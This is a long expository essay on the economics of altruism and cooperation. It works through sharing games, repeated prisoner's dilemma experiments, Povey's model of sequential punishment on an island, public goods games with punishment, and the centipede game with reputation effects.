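In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives the same material payoffs however altruistic the players are. In other games, altruists treat each other fairly well even when cooperation breaks down, so a breakdown is less of a threat. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, use this to argue that altruists can have trouble enforcing agreements. In a passage Povey quotes, they write that others may see an altruist as a "softy".

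Their example is a sharing game, which Alger and Weibull rework. Suppose Ann bakes bread and Ben makes cheese, and each decides what share of their own product to keep. The rest goes to the other. Each needs both foods, and Ann's material payoff is

(share of bread she keeps × share of cheese she receives)^¼.

Neither player can keep more than 99 percent. Sharing everything equally gives each player a payoff of 0.71, but two selfish players would each keep 99 percent and get only 0.32.

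Two altruists with the same α each keep a share 1/(1 + α) if they play once. If they play repeatedly, they can agree to share equally and threaten to play this one-shot equilibrium forever if either cheats. The last column below comes from Alger and Weibull's formula.

| α | Share each keeps in the one-shot equilibrium | Payoff to each in that equilibrium | Lowest δ for equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
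| 0 | 99% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 1/9 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 1/4 | 80% | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 3/7 | 70% | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| 2/3 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | Any δ |

A little altruism greatly improves the fallback, because a small gift matters most to someone who has almost none of the other food. It reduces the temptation to cheat by less, so players with α = 1/9 need about a third more patience than selfish players (Alger and Weibull put the increase at 40 percent). At δ = 0.3, selfish players could therefore share equally and get 0.71 each, while these altruists would fall back to 0.55.

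As α approaches 1, the required δ approaches 0.4. Alger and Weibull state that it goes to minus infinity, but they made an error in taking the limit. At exactly α = 1, there is no minimum δ, because perfect altruists have nothing to gain by cheating. Just below 1, the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment are both close to zero, but their ratio is not. This jump has little practical importance, since players with α = 2/3 already get 99 percent of the cooperative payoff in the one-shot equilibrium.

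As in the 6–2 game, we should ask whether another punishment would work better. Suppose that α = 1/9 and that after any cheating, both players keep 99 percent for one round, then return to equal sharing. If either is more generous during the harsh round, they repeat it.

| Situation, α = 1/9 | Ann's utility in that round |
|---|---|
| Both share equally | 0.786 |
| Ann cheats while Ben shares equally | 0.874 |
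| Both keep 99 percent | 0.350 |
| Ann is more generous in the harsh round | At most 0.373 |

Cheating gains Ann 0.089 but loses her 0.435 in the next round, so a δ of 0.20 is enough to deter her. She also goes through with the harsh round, because avoiding it would gain her at most 0.023 and bring another harsh round. Selfish players need a δ of at least 0.25 whatever the punishment, because their one-shot equilibrium is already the worst they can force on each other. So these altruists can sustain equal sharing with less patience than selfish players. The same is true at higher weights if the harsh round is milder. For example, at α = 0.5 a δ of about 0.16 is enough if both keep 81 percent in that round.

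Bernheim and Stark's result therefore holds for players who respond to cheating by returning to their one-shot behaviour, as many families may well do. A couple who fall out can return to ordinary, moderate generosity without planning to. A period of deliberate hardship, however, needs a shared understanding, and both would prefer to skip it when the time came.

In this game too, moralists need slightly more patience than altruists when both use the one-shot equilibrium as the punishment. Moralists with κ = 0.5 need a patience of at least 0.44, compared with 0.39 for altruists with α = 0.5.

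### Do generous people cooperate more?

Experimenters create an indefinitely repeated game by having a computer continue it after each round with a fixed probability. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) did this in *Who cooperates in repeated games* with 278 people, mostly students from the Boston area, and a 7/8 chance of another round. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. The computer also reversed one choice in eight, so players couldn't be sure whether a partner had meant to defect. Afterwards, everyone decided how much of $6 to give to a stranger, and 45 percent gave something.

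When cooperating gave the partner only 3 units, the errors left permanent defection as the only equilibrium for selfish players. In these sessions, givers cooperated about 16 percentage points more often than people who gave nothing. In the other sessions, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the difference was only about 4 points and not statistically significant, and people who gave nothing were, if anything, less likely than givers to defect all the time. Most participants said they cooperated mainly to earn more in the long run.

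This pattern makes sense if generosity matters mainly where self-interest gives no reason to cooperate. But the evidence for a difference between the two settings is limited. Only 72 people played the version without cooperative equilibria, and the difference was statistically significant only with controls for personal characteristics.

A correlation between people's generosity and their cooperation can also miss the effect of their partners. Generous people may defect because they expect others to, and selfish people may cooperate because it earns them more. *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* (Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi, 2025) addressed this by changing who played with whom. The 1,074 participants, students in Cologne and Bonn, first played a one-shot dilemma with T, R, P and S of €25, €15, €10 and €0. The researchers classified the 44 percent who chose to cooperate with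 a cooperator as prosocial, and the rest as selfish. They then formed groups of ten, whose members played 20 repeated games with changing partners.

In the main experiment, δ was 0.6, below the 0.67 that selfish players need to sustain cooperation, and participants knew what kind of group they were in. Further experiments withheld this information or raised δ to 0.8. The table shows how often players cooperated in the first round of a repeated game.

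| Version | Prosocial groups | Mixed groups | Selfish groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.6, composition announced | 72% | 35% | 18% |
| δ = 0.6, composition not announced | 68% | – | 22% |
| δ = 0.8, composition announced | 85% | – | 40% |

Cooperation in mixed groups began between the levels of the prosocial and selfish groups, but fell towards the selfish level. This helps to explain why studies that mix everyone together find only weak effects of generosity. The result with unannounced groups also shows that prosocial players could find out about each other by playing, without being told.

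But the prosocial players were not simple altruists. With these payoffs, the temptation and fear thresholds are both 2/3, so someone with a single altruism weight above 2/3 would cooperate even with a defector. Only 7 percent of participants did. In the repeated games, Kölle and colleagues estimate that 40 percent of play in prosocial groups followed tit for tat (start by cooperating, then copy the partner's last move), 20 percent followed grim trigger, and only 9 percent was unconditional cooperation. Prosocial participants were also more likely to follow an arbitrary rule at a cost to themselves in a separate task, so they may have cooperated as much because of norms as out of concern for their partners' earnings.

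A low rate of cooperation also doesn't prove that players lacked a cooperative equilibrium. By the formula for altruists, an α of 1/9 is enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation at δ = 0.6 with these payoffs. Some players classified as selfish may well have cared that much about their partners, but to cooperate they also had to expect their partners to cooperate. Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked participants which strategies they thought others would use, and found that these beliefs strongly predicted cooperation. Most people chose strategies that did well given their beliefs, and the beliefs became more accurate with experience.

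### How delay changes cooperation

In most of these experiments, δ is only the probability of another round. Participants receive all their money at the end of the session, so their patience doesn't matter. Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, instead had people make all their decisions in one session but paid them for successive rounds at weekly or monthly intervals. Those paid weekly cooperated more than those paid monthly.

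An early version of the study, in Kim (2017), *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics*, involved 226 students at Brown University, payoffs of $5, $4, $2 and $1, and a continuation probability of 0.75. Students cooperated in 83 percent of first rounds with weekly payments and 71 percent with monthly payments. This gap appeared only as they gained experience. Over all rounds, the rates were 72 and 63 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

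The theory predicts the direction of this effect but doesn't explain its size. The students' choices between earlier and later payments suggest that they valued money a week later at 0.90 of its present value and money a month later at 0.87. Multiplying by 0.75 gives a δ of 0.68 for weekly payments and 0.65 for monthly payments, both far above the 1/3 that selfish players need. Patience can also reduce the trust that cooperation requires, but the reduction here is small for a gap of 12 points. To choose grim trigger over permanent defection, a selfish player would need to believe there was about a 24 percent chance that their partner was playing grim trigger with weekly payments, and 26 percent with monthly payments.

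Kim also tested the effect of present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards. A common model multiplies the value of all later payoffs by a further factor β, which is below 1 for someone with present bias. With grim trigger, a selfish player in the 8–4 game cooperates if 4βδ/(1 − δ) is at least 2. At β = 0.7, the required δ rises from 0.33 to 0.42. If the first payment is also delayed, β applies to all the payments and no longer affects the choice.

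When Kim delayed every monthly payment by a month, first-round cooperation rose from 71 to 83 percent. This fits the theory, but present bias may not be the whole explanation, because the students' average β was close to 1 and nearly as many favoured the future as the present. In a separate experiment in the dissertation, online workers played one round each week. Those with more present bias cooperated less, but discount factors were unrelated to cooperation.

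The timing of other people's benefits also matters. *Intertemporal prosocial behavior*, by Persson, Tinghög and Västfjäll, describes an experiment by Kölle and Lauer in which people could keep money or contribute it to a group. Delaying the group's benefits by a year substantially reduced cooperation, while delaying the personal benefits increased it. An altruist who discounts everyone's payoffs alike would respond the same way. If Ann contributes now and Ben benefits in a year, she gives his benefit a weight of αδ instead of α.

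People may not discount everyone's payoffs in the same way, though. Persson and colleagues also report a study by Kölle and Wenner, who asked people to schedule paid work over three weeks. Participants showed present bias when they chose for themselves, but not when they chose for others or traded their own work off against someone else's.

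## Short-lived players who punish one another in turn

The players in the last section met repeatedly, so either could punish the other. But many people get only one chance to punish a wrongdoer, and some leave soon afterwards. Greaves and colleagues ask whether altruists can miss the best outcome because they cannot commit to punishing, and whether there is an optimal level of altruism. Povey's (2020) *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* offers a model that helps with both questions.

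The people of an island sit in their gardens drinking beer. At each turn a different person finishes a bottle and either walks to the bin or throws the bottle into somebody's garden. If they throw it, the garden's owner loses 1 and the thrower gains between 0 and 1 by avoiding the walk. Everyone can see how long the walk is. Each throw does more harm than good, so the best outcome is an island without litter. Each person acts only once but keeps a garden forever, and discounts the future by a factor δ.

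Suppose Ann finishes her bottle. The islanders can threaten that if she throws it, everyone who finishes a bottle later will throw theirs into her garden. Povey calls the three effects of altruism from the last section temptation, severity and willingness. To illustrate them with numbers, suppose the lengths of walks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and Ann's walk has length 1, so she is as tempted as anyone can be.

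The temptation effect is the helpful one, because altruism reduces Ann's gain from throwing. Throwing raises her own payoff by 1 and lowers a neighbour's by 1, so her utility rises by 1 − α. This gain is 1 if she is selfish and 0.6 if α = 0.4.

The severity effect weakens the incentive for good conduct. Each bottle that lands in Ann's garden harms her by 1, but it also saves the thrower a walk worth 0.5 on average, which she values at 0.5α. Each turn of punishment therefore lowers her utility by 1 − 0.5α. Similarly, a fine hurts an altruist less if the money goes to other people. Burning the money would restore the fine's severity but waste the money.

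The willingness effect also works against good conduct. Suppose Ben acts after Ann has thrown her bottle, and he is standing next to the bin. Throwing his bottle at her saves him nothing and costs him α in utility, because he cares about her garden. An altruistic Ben needs a reason to do it, and the islanders can give him one. If he refuses, they forget about Ann and aim every later bottle at him. Each of those bottles would then cost him 1, instead of the α that he would have felt on Ann's behalf. A cost of 1 in every later turn is worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so Ben throws if

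δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − α) ≥ α,

which simplifies to α ≤ δ.

### The weight that needs the least patience

As long as α is no higher than δ, everybody is willing to punish every time. Ann then walks to the bin if

δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 0.5α) ≥ 1 − α.

Selfish players need a δ of at least 0.5. As α rises from zero, temptation falls faster than severity, and the required δ falls too. This continues until α reaches δ, when people next to the bin start refusing to punish. From then on punishment weakens quickly, and more altruism makes good conduct harder to sustain. The turning point is where both conditions hold exactly. Substituting α for δ gives

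1.5α² − 3α + 1 = 0,

so α = 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.42. At this weight the island can stay clean with a δ of only 0.42, and no other weight below 1 works with so little patience.

(Povey states that pure self-interest is enough once δ exceeds 2/3, but by the paper's own condition 1/2 is enough. What changes at 2/3 is that the severity effect overtakes the temptation effect. Above it, as Povey's earlier thesis shows, even people who hate one another could keep the island clean.)

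The table compares this punishment with a simpler one, in which people aim at the offender but throw only when their walk is worth more than α, which is when they would have thrown anyway. The simpler punishment is equivalent to returning to one-shot behaviour in the repeated dilemma.

| α | Lowest δ with simple reversion | Lowest δ with the harshest credible punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
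| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 1 | Any δ | Any δ |

With simple reversion, every increase in altruism short of perfect altruism makes good conduct harder to sustain, much as in Bernheim and Stark's sharing game. Moderate altruism helps only when the islanders also punish those who refuse to punish. Even then the benefit here is modest, with the required δ falling from 0.50 to 0.42.

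On the island, with uniformly distributed walks, the harshest credible punishment continues at a constant intensity forever. In standard models of firms that collude, by contrast, the most effective punishment is a short price war followed by a return to high prices, which rewards firms for taking part in the war. Easing off later would also make the islanders more willing to punish today, but the offender would gain more from it than they would. Suppose α = 0.5 and the islanders cancel a future bottle that would have saved its thrower a walk worth 0.5. The offender gains 0.75 and an onlooker gains only 0.25. Povey proves that constant punishment is best whenever the probability density of walks stays below 1/α, so that no range of walks is too common. Otherwise it can be better to start harshly and ease off from the second turn.

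The scheme works only if the islanders all see who threw what, agree on the current target, and resist any proposal to forgive and start again. Povey (2018), in *The Limits to Altruism*, simply assumes that society can resist letting offenders off. The islanders must also be indifferent about whom they hit, which is unlikely if the offender is a friend.

### How the best weight depends on the gains

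The figure of 0.42 is specific to uniformly distributed walks. If the average walk is worth μ, the weight at which the two conditions meet is

α = [3 − √(5 − 4μ)] / [2(1 + μ)],

which rises from 0.38 to 0.50 as μ goes from 0 to 1. Povey's thesis treats this as the optimal weight, but the 2020 paper corrects it to a lower bound. The two can differ because a weight slightly above δ only stops people from punishing when their walk is very short, and this hardly matters if short walks are rare.

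Suppose the probability density of a walk is proportional to its length, so the average is 2/3. The formula gives 0.44, but the weight that needs the least patience is about 0.53. If the worth of walks is instead uniformly distributed from 0.5 upward, the formula in Povey's thesis gives a weight of 0.69. Everyone then gains at least 0.5 by throwing, so even quite altruistic people are willing to punish. The best weight is therefore higher where punishing serves the punisher's own interest, and no single weight is best for every society.

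### Almost perfect altruists

Perfect altruists never litter. But Povey proves that for any given δ below 1, good conduct cannot be sustained when α is close enough to 1, even with the harshest credible punishment and whatever the distribution of walks.

This happens because, as players approach perfect altruism, punishment shrinks even faster than the temptation to litter. Suppose α = 0.99 and δ = 0.9. If Ann's walk is worth 1, she gains 0.01 by throwing. Later players will punish her only if their own walks are worth more than about 0.989, so they throw a bottle her way in about one turn in ninety. Each bottle lowers her utility only slightly, because she values the thrower's gain almost as much as her own loss. All future punishment together lowers her utility by only about 0.0015, which is less than the 0.01 she gains, so she throws.

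Povey describes the resulting loss as non-negligible and concludes by warning against naive attempts to improve society by making individuals nicer. With uniformly distributed walks, though, the loss is small. At δ = 0.5, selfish players can keep the island clean, and the worst possible weight is about 0.77. People with that weight throw about 13 percent of their bottles, but only when the walk is almost as bad as the damage. The waste is less than 2 percent of what it would be if everyone always threw. Povey also finds that when players are too impatient for a clean island at any weight below 1, the best policy is to bring α as close to 1 as possible. The model therefore gives a reason not to rely on altruism alone, but only a weak reason to want less of it.

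### If players really are short-lived

Povey's islanders act only once but can be punished at any later time. Povey assumes this for simplicity, and refers to versions of the folk theorem for overlapping generations in which short lives make cooperation harder but not impossible.

Suppose first that people leave the island as soon as they have acted. Nobody can punish them, so they throw whenever the walk is worth more than α. Povey analyses this case as a single-move game, in which more altruism is always better.

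Now suppose everyone stays for one more turn after acting and then leaves. If Ann throws her bottle, Ben, who acts next, is supposed to throw his at her. If he refuses, Carol, who acts after him, throws hers at him. With uniformly distributed walks, the largest temptation is still 1 − α, but the punishment is now a single bottle, worth δ(1 − 0.5α). The next table uses δ = 0.8.

| α | Largest temptation | Punishment if people always carried it out | Punishment people will actually carry out |
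|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

Selfish players litter because a single bottle is too weak a punishment. Players with α = 0.5 behave well. At α = 0.65 the temptation to litter is even weaker, and certain punishment would easily deter it, but players near the bin would rather risk Carol throwing a bottle at them than throw one at Ann. This is the failure that Greaves and colleagues ask about, since these players would keep the island clean if they could commit to punishing.

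At this δ, good conduct is possible for weights between 0.33 and 0.61. Players with a weight of 0.5 need the least patience, a δ of 2/3, whereas selfish players would need a δ of 1. Moderate altruism therefore helps more here than on Povey's island, where selfish players needed only slightly more patience than the best altruists. Short lives limit punishment, so anything that reduces temptation matters more.

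### Altruism and anger in a public goods game

On the island, throwing a bottle at an offender saves the punisher a walk. In many other settings, punishing leaves the punisher worse off, and people do it because they are angry. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) studies how altruism interacts with this motive.

In their model, each member of a group chooses a contribution between 0 and 1 to a common project and can then pay to reduce other members' payoffs. Each member has a general altruism weight *a* and a reciprocity weight *r*. The weight they put on another member who contributes e is proportional to

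a + r(2e − 1).

The term in brackets runs from −1 for someone who contributes nothing to 1 for someone who contributes everything. Members punish anyone they give a negative weight, that is, anyone who contributes less than (r − a)/(2r). A higher *a* lowers this threshold, so people can contribute less without being punished.

Suppose a group has ten members. Each unit contributed adds 0.2 to every member's payoff, and contributing e units takes e²/2 from the contributor's payoff. Without punishment, a selfish member contributes 0.2. Now suppose every member has r = 0.3.

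| General altruism *a* | Contribution of each member | Material payoff of each member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.70 |

Up to *a* = 0.18, members contribute just enough to avoid punishment, and more altruism only lowers the contribution they need to make. Above 0.18, nobody would punish the contributions that members choose, and more altruism raises contributions again. But even at *a* = 1, the model's upper limit, members contribute less than they do with no general altruism. Hwang and Bowles show that a stronger reciprocity motive widens the range in which altruism does harm.

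These weights are smaller than they look, because Hwang and Bowles divide them by the number of other members. In a group of ten, *a* = 1 means an α of only 1/9 towards each person, before adding any reciprocity. If we extend the model beyond its limit, contributions return to 0.50 at an α of about 0.17, and everyone contributes fully at about 0.41. So altruism does harm in this example when people care very little about each other, while Povey's islanders do badly when they care a great deal. The difference arises because a little altruism softens anger towards someone who contributes slightly too little, but it takes much more to make people contribute for the group's sake.

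### Do altruists punish less?

Hwang and Bowles cite an experiment by Carpenter and co-authors in which American students played a public goods game with punishment. A student whose altruism was one standard deviation higher spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishing low contributors. The direction of this effect agrees with both models, but the effect is small, so altruism explains little of why some students punished more than others. In a study of Russian adults by Gächter and Herrmann, people who contributed more to the public good also punished low contributors less, after controlling for other people's contributions, how much less the target contributed than the punisher, and many personal characteristics. This study is weaker evidence about altruism, because people can contribute for other reasons, such as fear of punishment.

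Someone might punish an offender because they care about the rest of the group, whereas both models assume that caring about people makes us reluctant to hurt them. Suppose that punishing an offender costs Ben 1 and the offender 3, and prevents later harm worth 8 to other people. Ben punishes if 8α is at least 1 + 3α, which means α must be at least 0.2. In this case more altruism makes him more willing to punish. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter call costly punishment that benefits others "altruistic punishment", and Povey's thesis describes it as a way for a society to amplify a limited supply of altruism.

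The islanders cannot have this motive. An offender never acts again, so punishment cannot reform them, and Ben's bottle affects only Ann and himself. The reply is therefore strongest where offenders will have more chances to do harm, or where other people see the punishment and learn what to expect.

Experiments suggest that many people punish even when it can't do any good. Hwang and Bowles describe a one-shot game, studied by Falk and co-authors, in which 60 percent of cooperators punished defectors. The players would not meet again, and punishing cost the punisher as much as the target, so it could not narrow the gap between their payoffs. In an experiment by Fudenberg and Pathak, subjects kept punishing although they knew that nobody would learn about the punishments until the session was over. These people were probably acting on anger or a sense of justice. Some people may still punish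 for the good of the group, but the results show that punishment doesn't require that motive.

Hwang and Bowles accept that altruism could sometimes encourage punishment, because it might make people angrier on behalf of the victims and so offset their reluctance to hurt the offender. They also suggest that a group might do better if some members were altruists and others were reciprocators, because altruism could then not soften the punishers' anger. They have not worked this case out in detail. Such a mix would help explain how societies can value kindness and still enforce their rules, since only some people need to be willing to punish.

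### Would evolution produce the right weight?

*Punishment and the Potency of Group Selection*, another paper by Povey, gives a reason to doubt that biological or cultural evolution would favour moderate altruism, even if it helps groups to prosper. Within a group, selfish members tend to do better than altruists. Altruism can survive if the population is divided into groups and the more altruistic groups grow sufficiently faster than the selfish ones. Punishment reduces the altruistic groups' advantage, because it makes selfish people behave better.

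Povey uses a version of the island with three people, of whom only two act. The first can harm the second, and the second can then harm either the first or the third. A player who harms someone gains, say, 0.5, and the victim loses 1. Two strong altruists harm nobody. Without the threat of punishment, two selfish players would each harm someone, for a total net loss of 1. But the selfish second player will harm somebody in any case and doesn't care whom, so they can threaten to harm the first player if the first player harms them. The first player then harms nobody, which reduces the total net loss to 0.5 and halves the gap between the selfish group and the altruistic one.

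Altruists gain nothing from this threat, because they aren't willing to carry it out. A selfish player who moves before an altruist can harm the altruist without being punished. If chance decides who moves first, the selfish member of a mixed pair gets 0.5 on average and the altruist gets −0.5. Povey proves that altruism always survives more easily in a comparable prisoner's dilemma, where players cannot punish, than in this game.

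Other evolutionary models lead to the opposite conclusion about punishment. Povey's thesis discusses work by Robert Boyd and co-authors in which some people are born punishers, who cooperate and punish defectors even when this leaves them worse off. They reduce the gains from selfishness, which helps altruists survive. The conclusions differ because Boyd's punishers inherit a fixed behaviour, whereas Povey's players inherit an altruism weight and then choose what to do, so a strong altruist never becomes a punisher. The small effect in the student experiment suggests that real people's willingness to punish is partly separate from their altruism, so Povey's result probably applies to them only in part.

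Even players born to punish may die out. Hwang and Bowles describe models in which altruists who never punish gradually replace those who do, because they enjoy the same cooperation without sacrificing anything to enforce it. Once the punishers are gone, free riders replace the remaining altruists.

None of these models gives a reason to expect evolution to settle on the weight that needs the least patience. Povey's thesis predicts a compromise between the selfishness that benefits individuals within groups and the altruism that helps groups to compete, and this compromise could be well below the most useful weight. It is also unclear whether punishment benefits a society in the long run. Punishment improves the behaviour of existing selfish people but also allows more of them to survive, and in Povey's model either effect can be larger.

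## Games with a known last round

On Povey's island there was always another turn, so someone could always punish a litterer. When both players know which move is last, nobody can reward or punish that move, and this can change how they play from the start.

The centipede game is the standard example. Ann and Ben face two pots of money, one four times the size of the other, and take turns. On each turn, a player can take the larger pot, which ends the game and leaves the smaller pot to the other player, or pass, which doubles both pots. The original version had 100 moves, hence the name. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, used shorter versions, including this one with four moves.

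| What happens | Ann gets | Ben gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes on move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Ben takes on move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| Ann takes on move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 | $2.00 |
| Ben takes on move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 | $4.00 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 | $8.00 |

Working backwards from the end, as we did in the orchard, is called backward induction. On move 4, a selfish Ben prefers $3.20 to $1.60, so he takes. Ann foresees this on move 3 and prefers $1.60 to $0.80, so she would take then. Ben foresees that on move 2 and prefers $0.80 to $0.40, so he would take too. So on move 1 Ann takes 40 cents, and they get 50 cents in total when they could have had $8. A longer game wouldn't help, because the same argument would start from the new last move.

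### How much altruism keeps the game going

Suppose Ann is on move 3 and expects Ben to take on move 4. Passing costs her $0.80 and gains him $2.80, so she passes if her altruism weight α is above 0.80/2.80, or 2/7 (about 0.29). The threshold is the same on every move. On move 4, for example, passing costs Ben $1.60 and gains Ann $5.60.

Two players with weights above 2/7 therefore pass to the end and get $8 between them. If both weights are below 2/7 and both players know it, Ann takes immediately. Raising both weights from 0.28 to 0.29 multiplies the total by sixteen. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the damage from remaining selfishness shrank steadily as altruism grew, but here a small amount of selfishness at the end can remove the reason to pass at every earlier move.

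One altruist is enough to keep the game going until move 4. If Ben's weight is above 2/7 and Ann is selfish, she knows that he will pass on move 4, so she passes too and ends up with $6.40 of the $8 total. If Ann is the altruist and Ben is selfish, both pass until move 4, when Ben takes $3.20 and leaves her $0.80. The total is then only $4, so the altruist does more good by moving last.

A known last round has a similar effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where selfish players defect in the last round and therefore in every round before it. Altruists can escape this if a single round has more than one equilibrium, because they can then use the last round as a reward. In the 6–2 game from earlier sections, with both weights at 0.5, a single round is a game of chicken. Ann and Ben can agree to cooperate until the last round and then both randomise, which gives each a utility of 7.7 in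 that round. If one cheats earlier, the cheater has to cooperate alone from then on, for a utility of 5 per round. Cheating gains 1 at once but loses at least 2.7 later, so (ignoring discounting) they cooperate in every round but the last.

### Pretending to be an altruist

So far Ann and Ben have known each other's weights. Suppose instead that 5 percent of people have weights above 2/7 and always pass in the centipede game, that everyone else is selfish, and that nobody can tell who is who.

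On move 3, a selfish Ann can take $1.60, or pass and get $6.40 if Ben passes and $0.80 if he takes. She should pass if she thinks there is at least a 1/7 chance that he will pass. That is more than the 5 percent she started with, but Ben's pass on move 2 may have raised her estimate. If only altruists passed on move 2, Ann would know from Ben's pass that he was an altruist. She would then pass as well, so a selfish Ben would want to pass on move 2 too. But if a selfish Ben always passed on move 2, her estimate would stay at 5 percent, and she would take.

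In equilibrium, a selfish Ben therefore randomises on move 2, passing 32 percent of the time. Including altruists, 35 percent of Bens pass, and exactly 1/7 of those who pass are altruists. This makes a selfish Ann indifferent on move 3, where she passes about 10 percent of the time, just often enough to make passing on move 2 worthwhile for a selfish Ben. Everybody passes on move 1, and would do so even if only 2 percent of people were altruists.

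A weight below 2/7 has no effect when everyone's weight is known, but it becomes valuable in this setting. Suppose the other 95 percent have α = 0.2 instead of 0. They still take on move 4. But on move 3, Ann needs only a 4.5 percent chance that Ben will pass, because she minds less if he takes. The 5 percent of strong altruists are therefore enough to make her pass, even if she learned nothing from Ben's earlier pass. Knowing this, Ben always passes on move 2, and every game reaches move 4.

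| Population | What happens | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone selfish | Ann takes at once | $0.50 |
| Everyone has α = 0.2 | Ann takes at once | $0.50 |
| 5% above 2/7, the rest selfish | Most games end on move 2 or 3 | $1.48 |
| 5% above 2/7, the rest at 0.2 | Every game reaches move 4 | $4.20 |
| Everyone above 2/7 | Nobody takes | $8.00 |

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) introduced the idea that selfish players might build a false reputation in this way. In its main model, Ben thinks there is a small chance that Ann can only play tit for tat. If she defects when Ben has cooperated, he learns that she is selfish, and both defect from then on. A selfish Ann therefore keeps cooperating while many rounds remain. Ben cooperates too, because he may gain in every round and can be exploited only once if he stops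 as soon as she defects.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate most of the time. But the limit is loose. For the 8–4 game and a 5 percent chance of tit for tat, their formula rules out defection only while more than 143 rounds remain (setting aside equilibria that are worse for the players than another equilibrium). Even if Ben were certain that Ann played tit for tat, the formula would allow defection in the last ten rounds, though he should defect only in the last one.

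The doubt can also be very indirect. Ben may know that Ann is selfish, but as long as she isn't sure that he knows, she keeps up the act, and he pretends to believe it because he gains as well. A slight doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

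### Which altruists are worth imitating

A tit-for-tat player need not be an altruist, but Kreps and colleagues have another model that comes closer to altruism, in which each player suspects that the other might enjoy cooperating with a cooperator. In the 8–4 game, a player with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 fits this description. The players can then cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if each is unsure about the other. Cooperation is also no longer guaranteed, since the game has other equilibria in which it doesn't last.

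Stronger altruists do not help, because people who cooperate whatever the other player does give selfish players no reason to build a reputation, as Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) point out in *Cooperation without Reputation*. In the 8–4 game, these are people with weights above 2/3. They would cooperate with Ann in the last round even if she had just defected, so she gains nothing by cooperating earlier. In the centipede game, by contrast, selfish players do have a reason to imitate unconditional altruists, because taking ends the game and nobody has to carry out a punishment.

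A two-round version of the 8–4 game shows how reputation works. Suppose Ben has a weight of 0.5 with probability r and is otherwise selfish, and that an altruistic Ben cooperates in round 2 only if Ann cooperated in round 1. If Ann is selfish, cooperating in round 1 lowers her payoff by 2, but if Ben is an altruist, she can then exploit him in round 2 and get 10 instead of 4. Her expected gain of 6r makes up for the loss if r is at least 1/3. An altruistic Ben is willing to cooperate if the probability that Ann will cooperate is also at least 1/3. If at least a third of people are altruists, everyone can cooperate in round 1, and the selfish players exploit the altruists in round 2. In longer games a smaller share is enough, because some selfish players reveal early that they are selfish, which improves the reputations of the others.

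### What people do in the centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey recruited students from Caltech and Pasadena City College. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (Engineering & Science, 1994) reports that the 138 subjects kept the same role throughout a session and never met the same opponent twice. Only one took at every opportunity, while nine always passed. EconPort, an online economics resource, reports that the first player took immediately in 7 percent of four-move games, 1 percent of six-move games and 15 percent of games with higher stakes.

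The table compares our calculation for 5 percent altruists with the choices that *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine 1998) reports for the last five games of each session.

| Move | Passing if 5% are altruists and the rest selfish | Passing in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ann) | 100% | 92% |
| 2 (Ben) | 35% | 51% |
| 3 (Ann) | 14% | 25% |
| 4 (Ben) | 14% | 18% |

The pattern is similar, though people passed more often after the first move than the calculation predicts. McKelvey and Palfrey's own model also allows for mistakes. According to Cooper and colleagues, they estimated that about 5 percent of the subjects were altruists. Subjects took sooner in later games. *A Bayesian Sequential Experimental Study of Learning in Games* (El-Gamal, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1991) describes a related experiment with three moves and larger sums, in which 76 students played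 twice, with different partners. The results favoured a model in which people use the first game to revise their estimate of how common altruists are.

Levine's explanation involves many more altruists. Levine uses results from the ultimatum game to sort people into 28 percent altruists, 52 percent mildly spiteful people and 20 percent very spiteful people, and assumes that people can care more about a partner who seems kind. Levine then uses the last move of the centipede game to set the altruists' weight at 2/7. At that weight they are indifferent between taking and passing, so only some of them pass.

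The spite explains why three quarters of Anns took on move 3, which selfishness cannot explain. Since 18 percent of Bens passed on move 4, an Ann who passed on move 3 could expect 0.18 × $6.40 + 0.82 × $0.80, or $1.81, which is more than the $1.60 she would get by taking. Levine calculates that the choices before the last move fall short of the best ones by an average of 1.5 cents per player per game if people have the model's preferences, and by 14.5 cents if they are selfish. But some of those who took may not have realised how often others would pass.

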